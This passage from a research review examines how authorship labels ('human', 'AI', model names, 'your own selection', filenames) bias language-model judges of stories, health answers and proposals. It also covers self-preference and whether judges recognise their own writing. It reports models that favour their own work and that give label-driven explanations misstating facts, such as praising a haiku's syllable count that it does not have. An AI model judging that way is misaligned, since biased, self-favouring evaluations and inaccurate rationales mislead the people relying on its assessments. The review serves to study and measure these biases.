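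People saw only the original labels, so the comparison with humans holds only for those labels. Nobody knows whether neutral wording would have reduced the human effect as well. The size of the human effect also varies between experiments. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2025), raters could not tell human from machine texts in a blind test, yet they favored texts labeled "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30%, even when the labels were false.

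### Whether the models knew the book

Wright's translation first appeared in 1958, so the models' training data may well have included it. The prompt also hinted at the source by introducing the plain version as "Raymond Queneau's reference story" in every condition, including the blind one. A model trained on the book could have identified which of the two adaptations was the published one.

Haverals and Martin checked whether their human participants had read the book. About 8% had, and leaving them out changed the label effect only from 13.7 to 14.0 points. Haverals and Martin report no such check for the models.

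Recognition would mainly undermine the blind result. A judge that recognizes the published version might choose it for its reputation, so the even split could hide a preference for machine prose. Recognition alone could not produce the label effect, since the judge would recognize the same text under either label. But it could change the size of the effect, because a judge that recognizes a passage as Queneau's might discount a label crediting it to GPT-4.

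The results hint that something like this happened. The original labels moved the models' choices 19.6 points away from the blind rate when they were true and 14.7 points the other way when they were swapped. Neutral labels, without the names, moved them 10.1 and 13.0 points. Removing the names nearly halved the influence of true labels but only slightly reduced that of false ones. Queneau's name apparently helped his own text much more than it helped GPT-4's. The models may have recognized the book, or they may just have found his name implausible on GPT-4's prose. Using unpublished human exercises, or asking the models in a separate prompt to name the author of each text, would show which explanation is right.

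### Fourteen judges and fourteen authors

All the machine texts in the first experiment came from GPT-4, so the label effect might have been specific to them. In a second experiment, Haverals and Martin had fourteen models (the original thirteen and GPT-4) write all thirty exercises. Each model then judged every machine version against Queneau's in all three conditions, which gave 17,596 usable verdicts.

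The average label effect was 25.8 points. It ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 points across the 196 combinations of judge and author, but leaving out any single model kept the average between 23.6 and 27.1. Cohere's Command R was the most susceptible judge, with an average of 54.8 points. These results are good evidence that the effect is general among models of that generation, but weaker evidence about human writing, since the human side still consisted of the same thirty texts by one famous author.

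The judges' choices changed with the labels in 32.5% of cases. Given the overall shift of 25.8 points, they must have chosen whichever text had the human label in about 29% of cases, and whichever had the AI label in about 3%.

The models' explanations also changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised invented words such as "astrohelicoptering" in Queneau's science fiction when the labels were true, but called them excessive when the labels were swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a haiku by the model Mistral Nemo when it was labeled as human, on the grounds that it followed the five-seven-five syllable pattern more closely. That poem has four lines and doesn't follow the pattern, while the rejected poem by Queneau follows it exactly.

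Haverals and Martin had three language models classify the arguments in all these explanations, and compared the results with those of two human coders on 98 pairs. Among cases where the judge used the same type of argument under both labelings, arguments about vocabulary and sound switched from one text to the other 31.4% of the time, compared with only 9.0% for arguments about clarity. However, each judge gave its choice before explaining it, so the explanations show how judges defend a label-driven choice, not how they arrive at it.

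### One kind of author, several labels

Researchers can also test labels on texts that all have the same true source. Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, had ChatGPT write three Italian stories in the style of Roald Dahl. They told four models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B) that the author was a human, an AI, or a human and an AI working together. Each model filled in a questionnaire 100 times for every story and label, giving 3,600 responses across the four models.

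| Average rating | Human | Human and AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1 to 7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting (1 to 7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Could win a literary prize (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should be taught in schools (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

Crediting a human co-author restored most of the story's appeal, but only about half of its literary standing. Answers to more factual questions, such as whether the story contained violence or body-shaming, differed by less than five percentage points between labels. An author's fame could not have affected this result, because the human label named nobody.

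The 3,600 questionnaires are repeated answers by four models about three stories, so they provide less evidence than 3,600 independent answers would. An experiment in which every item has the same true source can measure a label effect but not a source effect, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out about similar research on people.

Rospocher and colleagues also had no unlabeled condition, so they cannot tell whether "human" raised the ratings or "AI" lowered them. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) included an unlabeled condition when it had people read comments that sometimes contained logical fallacies. Among participants who correctly identified their label, average trust was 3.69 for comments with a human label, 2.88 with an AI label and 2.71 with no label. The gap between the two labels arose because the human label raised trust. Haverals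 and Martin's blind condition cannot separate the two possibilities either, because their other conditions always put a label on both texts. Separating them would require single texts, or pairs in which only one text has a label.

### Nationalities and named models

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had models rate single texts with and without labels. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements per topic on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. All four then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition had no label. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or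 to one of the four models by name.

Without labels, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and author. Nationality labels changed agreement the most. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.18 points overall. On international relations, it lowered DeepSeek's agreement by about 24 points and Grok 2's by about 14. Labeling the author as an AI had a much smaller effect. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's news release on the *Science Advances* version, reports that most models agreed slightly less when the text was attributed to another AI.

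One of Germani and Spitale's examples shows how a label can change the task itself. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The second rating therefore seems to reflect whether the argument suits the speaker rather than the argument itself. Such a label effect isn't simply a liking or dislike for the source, and the same label can also raise agreement on other topics. DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese person.

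Three of the four models also agreed less with a statement, on average, when told they had written it. Distrust of other machines doesn't easily explain this. Any mention of a source may make some models more critical, in which case comparing an "AI" label with no label would exaggerate the effect of the word "AI".

Model names carry reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write blog posts on the same ten titles. The three models then voted for the best post on each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this with no names, with true names and with two rotations of false names, so that every post appeared under each of the three names.

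Posts did well under Claude's name and badly under Gemini's, whoever had written them. Claude gave its own posts 60% of its votes when they were labeled as Claude's and 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Gemini gave its own posts 11% of its votes when they were labeled as Gemini's and 51% when they were labeled as Claude's. Changing the labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points and ratings by up to 12. Votes exaggerate small changes of opinion, because a slightly better opinion of one post can move the whole vote to it from another.

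Saraf and colleagues write that judges in the first rotation favored whatever they believed to be their own work, but the figures they cite don't fit this. Gemini's 51% share went to posts labeled as Claude's, and Claude's highest share, 54%, went to posts labeled as ChatGPT's. In both cases the judge had written the posts itself. This looks more like a mixture of reputation and a taste for the judge's own prose than a preference for its own name. The result is rough because there were only ten titles, but it shows that a label such as "written by GPT-4" mixes a reaction to machines with a reaction to one product. Experimenters can reduce this problem by telling a judge that a text is its own without naming the model, or make the cue less conspicuous by putting it in a file name.

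### What judges attend to

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 150 health questions, each with one answer by human professionals and another by GPT-4o. Every answer appeared once with the label "Human Authored" and once with the label "AI-Generated". Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 5. So did 40 people without medical training, who each read twelve answers while a camera tracked their eyes.

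The people's average ratings follow the arithmetic of the invented example at the start almost exactly:

| Trust, rated by people | "Human" label | "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Human answer | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Machine answer | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The machine answers lead by 0.11 with true labels and by 0.36 with swapped ones, which gives a label effect of about 0.13 and a source effect of about 0.24. By these averages, the source effect is the larger of the two, although Sun and colleagues call it the smaller.

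The models' ratings followed the same pattern. All eight models rated an answer as more trustworthy when it had a human label, in most cases by a statistically significant margin, and all eight gave higher ratings to the answers that GPT-4o had written. GPT-4o's answers may have deserved those higher ratings, because experts checked that the two sets of answers were comparable in length, format and relevance, but answers can match on all three without being equally trustworthy.

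Sun and colleagues then looked inside six open models for signs of the label's influence. They measured attention, the set of weights that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the model's next step, and compared the label with the answer:

$$\text{LogRatio} = \log\frac{\text{attention to label} \,/\, \text{tokens in label}}{\text{attention to answer} \,/\, \text{tokens in answer}}$$

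A positive value means that the average token in the label received more attention than the average token in the answer. The values were positive for both labels, and higher for "human" than for "AI". The answer could still have received more attention in total, because it can have many more tokens. For example, if a label of 5 tokens gets 5% of the attention and an answer of 200 tokens gets 40%, each label token gets five times as much as each answer token, but the whole answer gets eight times as much as the whole label.

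The models were also less certain of their ratings under the AI label, spreading their probability more evenly over the five possible scores. Human participants looked at the label more often when it read "human" and at the answer more often when the label read "AI", as if the AI label had prompted them to check the content.

Sun and colleagues treat these measurements as correlates, not causes. To show that attention to the label raises the score, a researcher would have to block that attention and see whether the score falls. A short phrase in a prominent place might also attract attention whatever it meant, so Sun and colleagues added a placebo, a label in the same position and format that read only "[TAG]". If "human" and "AI" differ in a way that the placebo doesn't reproduce, the difference must come from their meaning. The same placebo would help with Germani and Spitale's puzzle,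 because it separates the effect of an AI label from the effect of having any label.

### Blind favoritism and the penalty for "AI"

In Laurito and colleagues' blind experiment, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time. If a general liking for machines caused this preference, labeling the machine text should strengthen it. In the experiments by Haverals and Martin, Rospocher and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues, such labels weakened the preference for machine text. A general liking for machines therefore can't explain favoritism without labels. The health answers show this most clearly, because the same judges preferred the machine's answers and marked them down for the AI label.

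The label results also make it less likely that judges in blind tests detect machine authorship and reward it, since a judge that treated its own detection like a label would penalize the machine text. Recognition could still play a role, because a model might have learned to respond critically to the word "AI" while favoring the prose that usually goes with it.

As in the invented example, the two tendencies can hide each other. With fourteen authors, models slightly favored the machine texts when they saw no authorship labels, but a test with only true labels would have shown a clear preference for human writing.

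Researchers don't yet know why models penalize the label. Haverals and Martin suggest that "AI" often appears beside criticism in training data, and that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people. Sun and colleagues also suspect that models inherit the habit from human raters. Neither team tested this by comparing the same model before and after such training. The strength of the penalty also varies by task. *Label Over Logic?* found that source labels biased people's judgments of fallacies more than models' judgments, the opposite of the result with Queneau.

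### Suggestive prompts and unlabeled texts

Mentioning authorship in a prompt can also lead the judge to use it, because people usually mention what they consider relevant and a model may treat its instructions the same way. Rospocher and colleagues began one question with "Considering the stated authorship", which comes close to requesting a label effect. A model keeps no memory between prompts, so it can't detect that the labels were swapped from one prompt to the next. But if a single prompt shows both "human" and "AI" labels, the model may infer the purpose of the test and give the answer that seems expected. An experimenter could make the purpose less obvious by listing the author among routine details such as the date and word count.

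A label's effect can also depend on its context. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, in which an AI label lowered people's trust only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. If models behave similarly, the effect of showing two contrasting labels won't predict the effect of showing one label alone.

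In ordinary use, text often has no authorship label. A model that screens résumés or compares products may see only the text, in which case the size of its label effect can't be used to predict its choices. Saraf and colleagues recommend hiding authors' names, but this would remove only the label effect. The University of Zurich suggests asking each question twice, with and without the source. Comparing the answers would reveal a reaction to the label, but not a preference for machine prose, which would affect both answers.

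## Crossing true authorship with labels in one experiment

When Haverals and Martin swapped the labels on a pair of texts, both labels changed at once and the judge made a single choice. Such a choice can't show whether a label's effect depends on who really wrote the text. Testing that requires a separate score for every combination of true source and label.

Two 2026 experiments collected such scores to study self-preference, and their results seem to conflict. Chae and colleagues found that judges gave work higher scores when told it was their own, and that it made no difference whether this was true. Popov (2026) found in *Same Text, Different Filename* that true authorship mattered more than seeing the judge's own name on the file.

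### Four scores and one equation

In the simplest version, the work is either the judge's own or another model's, and the prompt attributes it to one or the other. This two-by-two design has four combinations, two of them with false labels. Chae and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L L + \beta_A A + \beta_{LA}(L \times A) + \text{judge} + \text{item} + \text{noise}$$

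*L* is 1 when the label attributes the work to the judge, and *A* is 1 when the judge really produced it. The judge term accounts for differences in strictness between judges, and the item term accounts for multiple scores of the same work. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what the coefficients mean.

| Average score | Label: the judge's own | Label: another model's |
|---|---|---|
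| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The starting point, *β*₀, is 4.48, the score for another model's work with a true label. Changing only the label raises the score to 4.91, so *β*<sub>L</sub> is 0.43. Changing only the source raises it from 4.48 to 4.50, so *β*<sub>A</sub> is 0.02. If these two effects added up, the judge's own work with a true label would score 4.93. It scored 4.92, so the interaction, *β*<sub>LA</sub>, is −0.01.

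*β*<sub>L</sub> is the label effect on other models' work only. The label effect on the judge's own work is *β*<sub>L</sub> plus *β*<sub>LA</sub>, or 0.42. The difference is unimportant here because the interaction is small, but with a large interaction *β*<sub>L</sub> should not be read as the label effect on all work.

A combination of authorship and label can score higher than either part alone without any interaction between the two. In the health experiment by Sun and colleagues, people trusted machine answers with a human label most, rating them 0.36 points above human answers with an AI label. The separate effects of machine authorship and the human label account for 0.33 of those points. The interaction, which is the extra trust specific to machine answers with a human label, accounts for the other 0.03.

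*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this confusion occurs in research on how models treat people with several identities, such as Muslim women. The study used 150 artificial datasets built with no interactions. The usual criterion, that a combination must stand out more than each identity alone, still flagged an average of 66 of the 738 groups in each dataset.

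Rounding answers to a rating scale can create interactions between label and true authorship. Suppose a label raises a judge's opinion of every text by 0.3, and the judge gives only whole numbers. A text at 4.3 moves to 4.6, so its score rises from 4 to 5. A text at 4.0 moves to 4.3 and still gets a 4. If one source tends to produce texts like the first, the label will seem to have a larger effect on that source's texts.

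### How differences in quality can look like favoritism

Blind self-preference is also an interaction, between judge and author, and Żatuchin's equation for the product descriptions included a term for it. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) shows how differences in quality can produce such an interaction without favoritism.

They studied papers and reviews from machine learning conferences, and used word frequencies to estimate which ones people had written with help from a language model. At one conference, ICLR, human papers scored 0.253 points higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human reviews, while AI-assisted papers scored 0.629 points higher. The difference between these gaps, an interaction of 0.376 points, suggests that AI-assisted reviewers favor AI-assisted papers.

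When Sharma and colleagues compared only reviews of the same paper, the interaction shrank to 0.096 and was no longer statistically significant. AI-assisted reviews were lenient toward all weak papers, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones, making up 6.2% of the lowest quality group and 2.2% of the highest. Any judge who avoids low scores can seem to favor whoever writes the weakest texts, and both self-preference experiments are open to this error.

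### Selections instead of prose

Chae and colleagues removed wording from the comparison by having models select story constraints instead of writing stories. Each constraint was a single sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 constraints from a fixed pool of 200, for a total of 300 selections. The judge saw each selection as a shuffled list of these sentences.

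The selections still carried a signature of the model that made them. A simple classifier, which found the most similar selections and checked which models had made them, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But the signature was much stronger for some models than for others. Two selections by GPT-5.5 typically shared 11 or 12 of their 20 constraints, while two by Mistral Large 3 typically shared fewer than three, compared with two for random picking. The classifier identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's selections but only three of Mistral's.

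The classifier could also use 299 other selections whose makers were known, while a judge saw one selection at a time. Chae and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak for judges to recognize their own work, but they report no test of this.

### Self-preference without labels

All ten models first scored every selection without labels, three times each. They rated originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the elements depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether there is a story worth telling). Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than the others. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher. At the other extreme, Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 lower. However, nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, and GPT-5.5's also did well across judges, so much of the gap for these two probably reflects quality.

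To account for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression that controls for each judge's severity, the general appeal of each model's selections and the quality of each selection. Across all ten judges, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. They then excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores on every scale. Self-preference among the other eight was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

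A judge that barely distinguishes between selections could still appear to favor its own. Mistral's average scores show little sign of favoritism, at 5.94 for its own selections and 6.02 for everyone else's. But if the other judges considered Mistral's selections weak, the regression would predict a low score from Mistral too, and would treat its usual 6 as favoritism toward itself. This is the same error as with the lenient reviewers, and it is a good reason to leave such judges out.

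The estimate of zero is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because this regression assumes that all judges have the same degree of self-preference. Chae and colleagues also fitted a version to all ten judges that lets self-preference vary between them. The average was still 0.18, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, and the standard deviation between judges was 0.41. The blind experiment therefore found no reliable self-preference common to all judges, but some may still favor or disfavor their own selections considerably.

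Chae and colleagues also count the blind result as evidence against the perplexity hypothesis, since a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But the sentences were the same for every model and appeared in random order, so the design removed differences in wording and, with them, most differences in predictability.

### The label "your own selection"

For the labeled experiment, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs for each judge, each with one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge's average blind scores for the two selections could differ by at most 0.25 points, and its scores on each scale by at most one point. The judge then scored each selection separately, three times under each label, for a total of 4,800 runs. The opening sentence of the prompt attributed the selection either to the judge ("your own selection") or to "another language model".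 Neither label names a product, which rules out the reputation effects that Saraf and colleagues found.

The 0.43-point label effect is an average over four scales, with the smallest effect for coherence (0.29) and the largest for dimensionality (0.57). Every judge gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the other. Comparing these scores with the blind scores shows which label caused the difference.

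| Judge | Change with "your own selection" | Change with "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

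The first six judges raised their scores under one label and lowered them under the other. For DeepSeek and Claude, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease was. Llama lowered its scores under both labels, but less when the selection was labeled as its own.

Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "another language model" label subtracted 0.28, so about two thirds of the label effect is a penalty. This makes the effect harder to interpret, because "another language model" means both that the judge didn't make the selection and that a machine did. Judges in other experiments penalized AI labels that didn't refer to the judge. Some of the 0.28 may be that same penalty for AI labels, and a third label such as "someone else's selection" would help show how much. The 0.15 is clearer evidence that judges favor what they believe to be their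 own.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary documents. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in a uniform style. Across 85 pairs with similar blind scores, the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10. It raised ratings for novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, and had no clear effect on ratings for expected effectiveness.

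The feasibility rating, however, fell by 0.12. The evidence for this fall is weaker than for the rise in the overall rating (p = 0.016), but if it is real, judges don't simply raise every rating of work labeled as their own. They may rate a proposal as less feasible when they rate it as more novel.

### What matching on the judge's own scores hides

In both labeled experiments, the source effect was close to zero. This does not show that only the label matters, because the researchers had matched each pair on the same judge's blind scores. Any favoritism in those scores therefore also went into the matching.

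Suppose Kimi adds half a point to everything it selected. A selection that deserves a 4.0 then gets a 4.5 and is paired with another model's selection that got a 4.5 and deserved it. In the labeled experiment, both get about the same score again, so the source effect is zero even though Kimi still favors its own work by half a point. Chae and colleagues themselves describe the source term as a check that the matching worked, and it can serve only as that check.

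The match isn't perfect, because blind scores are partly noise. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* reports that matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings but creates it in others, through regression to the mean. Kimi's blind averages were 4.88 for its own selections and 3.79 for the rest. A pair matched at 4.3 would combine a below-average selection of Kimi's own with an above-average one by another model. To the extent that these scores were due to luck, the next scores would move back toward the two averages, and Kimi's own selection would score higher. For judges that rated their own work lower, such as Grok, the other model's selection would score higher. Across ten judges, these errors may largely cancel.

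The interaction is still informative despite the matching, because equal blind scores don't determine how much a label will change them. An interaction of −0.01 means the label changed scores by about the same amount for both kinds of selection. The source term is also evidence that labels didn't prompt judges to work out the true source. A judge that saw through false labels would have penalized its own selections less when the prompt credited another model, and rewarded other models' selections less when the prompt credited the judge. Its own selections would then have scored higher overall, despite the equal blind scores.

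A researcher can keep the judge's own preference visible by matching on something other than that judge's scores. Yang and colleagues matched on reference grades, and Roytburg and colleagues matched on the correctness of the answers. Chae and colleagues already have suitable data, since nine other judges scored every selection. They could match pairs on the average of those nine scores and then see whether the tenth judge prefers its own selections.

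### A name in the filename

Popov kept the wording of each text the same and changed only the filename. The first experiment used four unpublished texts Popov had written without AI: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, part of a popular book, and an answer to an exam question labeled "Cournot", after the economist. Three judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, rated writing quality from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. The file was called either "Document" or "Document_from_" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge rated each combination of text and filename 152 times, giving 10,944 ratings in total.

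The table shows the average effect of each kind of name compared with the plain filename, as calculated from Popov's published contrasts.

| Judge | Its own name | Rival models' names | Sergey | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.18 | +0.28 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.13 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

Claude Sonnet apparently preferred documents with any name to those with none. The three model names added about 0.25 points on average, the same as "Sergey". Popov writes that Sonnet preferred model names to human ones on average, but that comparison averages "Sergey" with the plain filename, which scored badly. The other two judges rewarded human names and penalized model names. None of the three clearly favored its own name, but none had written the texts.

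In the second experiment, models from the same three companies each wrote one text for each of 30 briefs, which ranged from an essay on a Mars colony to a report on sleep deprivation. Each judge scored each of the 90 texts 12 times under each of eight filenames, which produced 25,920 valid responses. This design let Popov measure source effects as well as label effects.

| Judge | Text by its own family, plain filename | Its own name instead of a rival's, on its own family's text | Model names instead of human names |
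|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

For every judge, the source effect is larger than the effect of its own name as a label, and it is consistent across subjects. Gemini favored its own family's text on all 30 briefs and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29, while Sonnet disfavored its own on 25. All three judges preferred human names to model names by about 0.12 points, in line with what Sun and colleagues found for health answers.

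To calculate the source effect, Popov predicted how each judge would score its own family's text if it had no special preference. With three judges and three writers, the prediction for OpenAI's judge amounts to

$$\hat{s}_{OO} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{OA} + s_{GO} - s_{GA}) + (s_{OG} + s_{AO} - s_{AG})\big]$$

where the first letter stands for the judge, the second for the writer, and O, A and G for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The first half takes Sol's score for Anthropic's text and adjusts it by how much better or worse Gemini rated OpenAI's text than Anthropic's. The second half exchanges the roles of Anthropic and Google. The source effect is the real score minus this prediction.

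The prediction accounts for quality only if all judges use the scale in the same way. Suppose Sonnet and Gemini rate OpenAI's texts one point below the others, and Sol agrees with them but halves every difference in its ratings. Sol will rate OpenAI's texts half a point below the others instead of the predicted full point, and the calculation will give a self-preference of +0.5. This is a realistic concern because all of Sol's ratings in the first experiment were between 4.6 and 6.5, while Sonnet's ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. Consistent results across briefs don't rule out this difference in scale use. Blind ratings from people would help to show how much the three companies' texts differ in quality.

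### Label effects that differ from text to text

Averages over texts leave out much of what Popov found. A label effect can be split into a part that is the same for every text and a part that is specific to each one:

$$\text{effect of label } l \text{ on text } d = \lambda_l + \delta_{dl}$$

The specific parts, *δ*, average to zero across texts, so an overall average shows only the persistent part, *λ*. Two comparisons from the experiment with human texts show how much averaging can hide.

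| Text | Claude Sonnet: "Claude" instead of a rival's name | Gemini: "Chen" instead of "Sergey" |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Book | −0.56 | −0.35 |
| Chess | −0.49 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.75 | +0.24 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.05 |

A person called Chen would gain a quarter of a point on the exam answer and lose more than a third of a point on the book. These differences matter because an author submits a particular text, but an audit that reported only the bottom row would find almost no bias. Across all six filenames, Sonnet's rating of the book varied by up to 0.85 points, almost half of the 1.9-point gap between its average ratings for the best and worst of the four texts.

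With so few texts, even the averages are uncertain. Popov reports a standard error of 0.02 for the −0.10 in the bottom row, but this reflects the many repetitions and applies only to these four texts. If the four are treated as a sample of what people might submit, the standard error is about 0.30, and the 95% confidence interval goes from roughly −1.1 to +0.9. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same point about brain imaging, where researchers recruit many volunteers but show them only a few pictures or words. More repetitions cannot make up for too few texts, so Popov's second experiment treats the 30 briefs, rather than the thousands of ratings, as the sample.

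In that experiment, the persistent part accounted for 64% of the variation due to labels for GPT-6.1 Sol, 63% for Gemini and 18% for Claude Sonnet. Popov describes the text-specific part as at least as large as the persistent one, but by these figures that is true only of Sonnet.

Sonnet's tendency to reuse a few scores may explain some of the difference. In the first experiment, three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76% of its ratings. A label that slightly raised Sonnet's assessment of every text could lift a borderline text from 4.5 to 5.8 and leave another at 4.5, as in the rounding case that Rahul and colleagues describe. But this can only change the size of an effect, not its direction, so it doesn't explain why Claude's name raised the exam answer's score and lowered the book's.

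The way the judge receives the file also matters. The service Popov used to reach the models removed the names of uploaded files, so Popov put the filename in the prompt. Popov later tried three ways of giving Sonnet the exam answer. With the original method, Claude's name added 0.69 points. When another Claude model opened the Sonnet sessions, the name added 0.01 points with the text in the prompt and subtracted 0.28 with an uploaded file. These trials cover only one text and one judge, but they suggest that text-specific label effects may not carry over from an experiment to a real reviewing tool.

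### Why the two experiments disagree

The source effect of 0.02 is not directly comparable with Popov's source effects of up to 0.55, because it comes from pairs matched on the judge's own scores and Popov did no matching. The fair comparison is with the unlabeled scores of Chae and colleagues, which give closer results. Popov's three source effects average 0.20, with large differences in both directions. The ten judges of Chae and colleagues averaged 0.18, also with large differences between judges, although the two studies used different scales and sets of judges.

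If there is a real difference in source effects, wording is a plausible reason. Popov's judges read complete texts, with each model's phrasing, structure and choice of arguments, while the judges of Chae and colleagues saw only which sentences a model had picked. A preference for familiar prose could therefore affect only Popov's judges. The research proposals can't show whether wording is the reason, because they had both a uniform style and matched scores. A better test would repeat Popov's blind comparison after a fourth model had rewritten all 90 texts in the same style. If the source effects disappeared while people still saw the same differences in quality, wording would be the likely cause.

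The labels differ even more than the texts. The phrase "your own selection" explicitly identifies the work as the judge's own. A filename such as "Document_from_Claude" does so only if the judge notices the name, takes "from" to mean "written by" and identifies itself as Claude. The name also carries a reputation. Gemini's bonus of 0.16 for its own name might reflect self-preference or just the brand's good reputation. If the other two judges also gave the name "Gemini" a bonus, reputation would be the better explanation.

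The label's effect also depended on the task. On story selections, the "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points, or 7% of the scale's range. On research proposals, it raised them by about 2% of the range, not much more than the 1.6% effect of Gemini's own name on its scores. Judging the narrative depth of a list of plot elements is a matter of taste, which may leave more room for a label to influence the score.

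A single experiment could separate these explanations. It would use ordinary texts, matched on outside judges' ratings, and show each one under the labels "your own", "another language model", the judge's brand and a rival's brand. If "your own" raised the score and the judge's brand didn't, the judge might not connect the brand with itself.

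## Changing a model's ability to recognize itself or its belief about who it is

Mahbub and Feng's synonym edits and Pombal and colleagues' split by recognition left unclear whether models favor their own texts because they recognize them.

Another approach keeps the text the same and changes the model judging it. Researchers have trained judges to recognize their own writing, altered a model's activations while it reads, and told models that they are a different product. Since the judge sees the same texts before and after, a change in quality or style can't explain a change in its choices. But an intervention meant to change recognition may also change other things about the judge.

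### Training a judge to recognize its own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets that include human summaries, XSUM (a single sentence per article) and CNN/DailyMail (a few short highlights). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized the same articles. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one from another source and asked it, in separate prompts, to pick the one it had written or the one it preferred. A model's score on each question is the average probability it gave its own summary over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 means no tendency either way.

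Without training, GPT-4 had recognition scores of 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN, and preference scores of 0.71 and 0.91. The other two models had recognition scores close to 0.5.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries of 500 articles, labeled with the right answer to the authorship question, and tested them on the other 500. When GPT-3.5 was trained on CNN articles, its recognition score on new CNN articles rose from 0.48 to 0.96, and its preference score rose from 0.43 to 0.97, although it had not been trained on preference. Training it on XSUM articles raised both scores to 0.90 on XSUM, and to 0.74 and 0.75 on CNN. When the researchers plotted the two scores against each other for all their models, the points lay roughly along a line.

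They report that both models exceeded 90% accuracy at recognition after training. The detailed results support this claim much better for GPT-3.5 than for Llama 2, whose average recognition score never exceeded 0.80. After training on CNN data, Llama 2 still changed its answer in 93% of CNN pairs when the order of the summaries was swapped.

### What the control trainings can rule out

Any fine-tuning might have changed both scores, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained the models on tasks unrelated to authorship. These models learned to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on CNN articles after training on other CNN articles.

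| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A random answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

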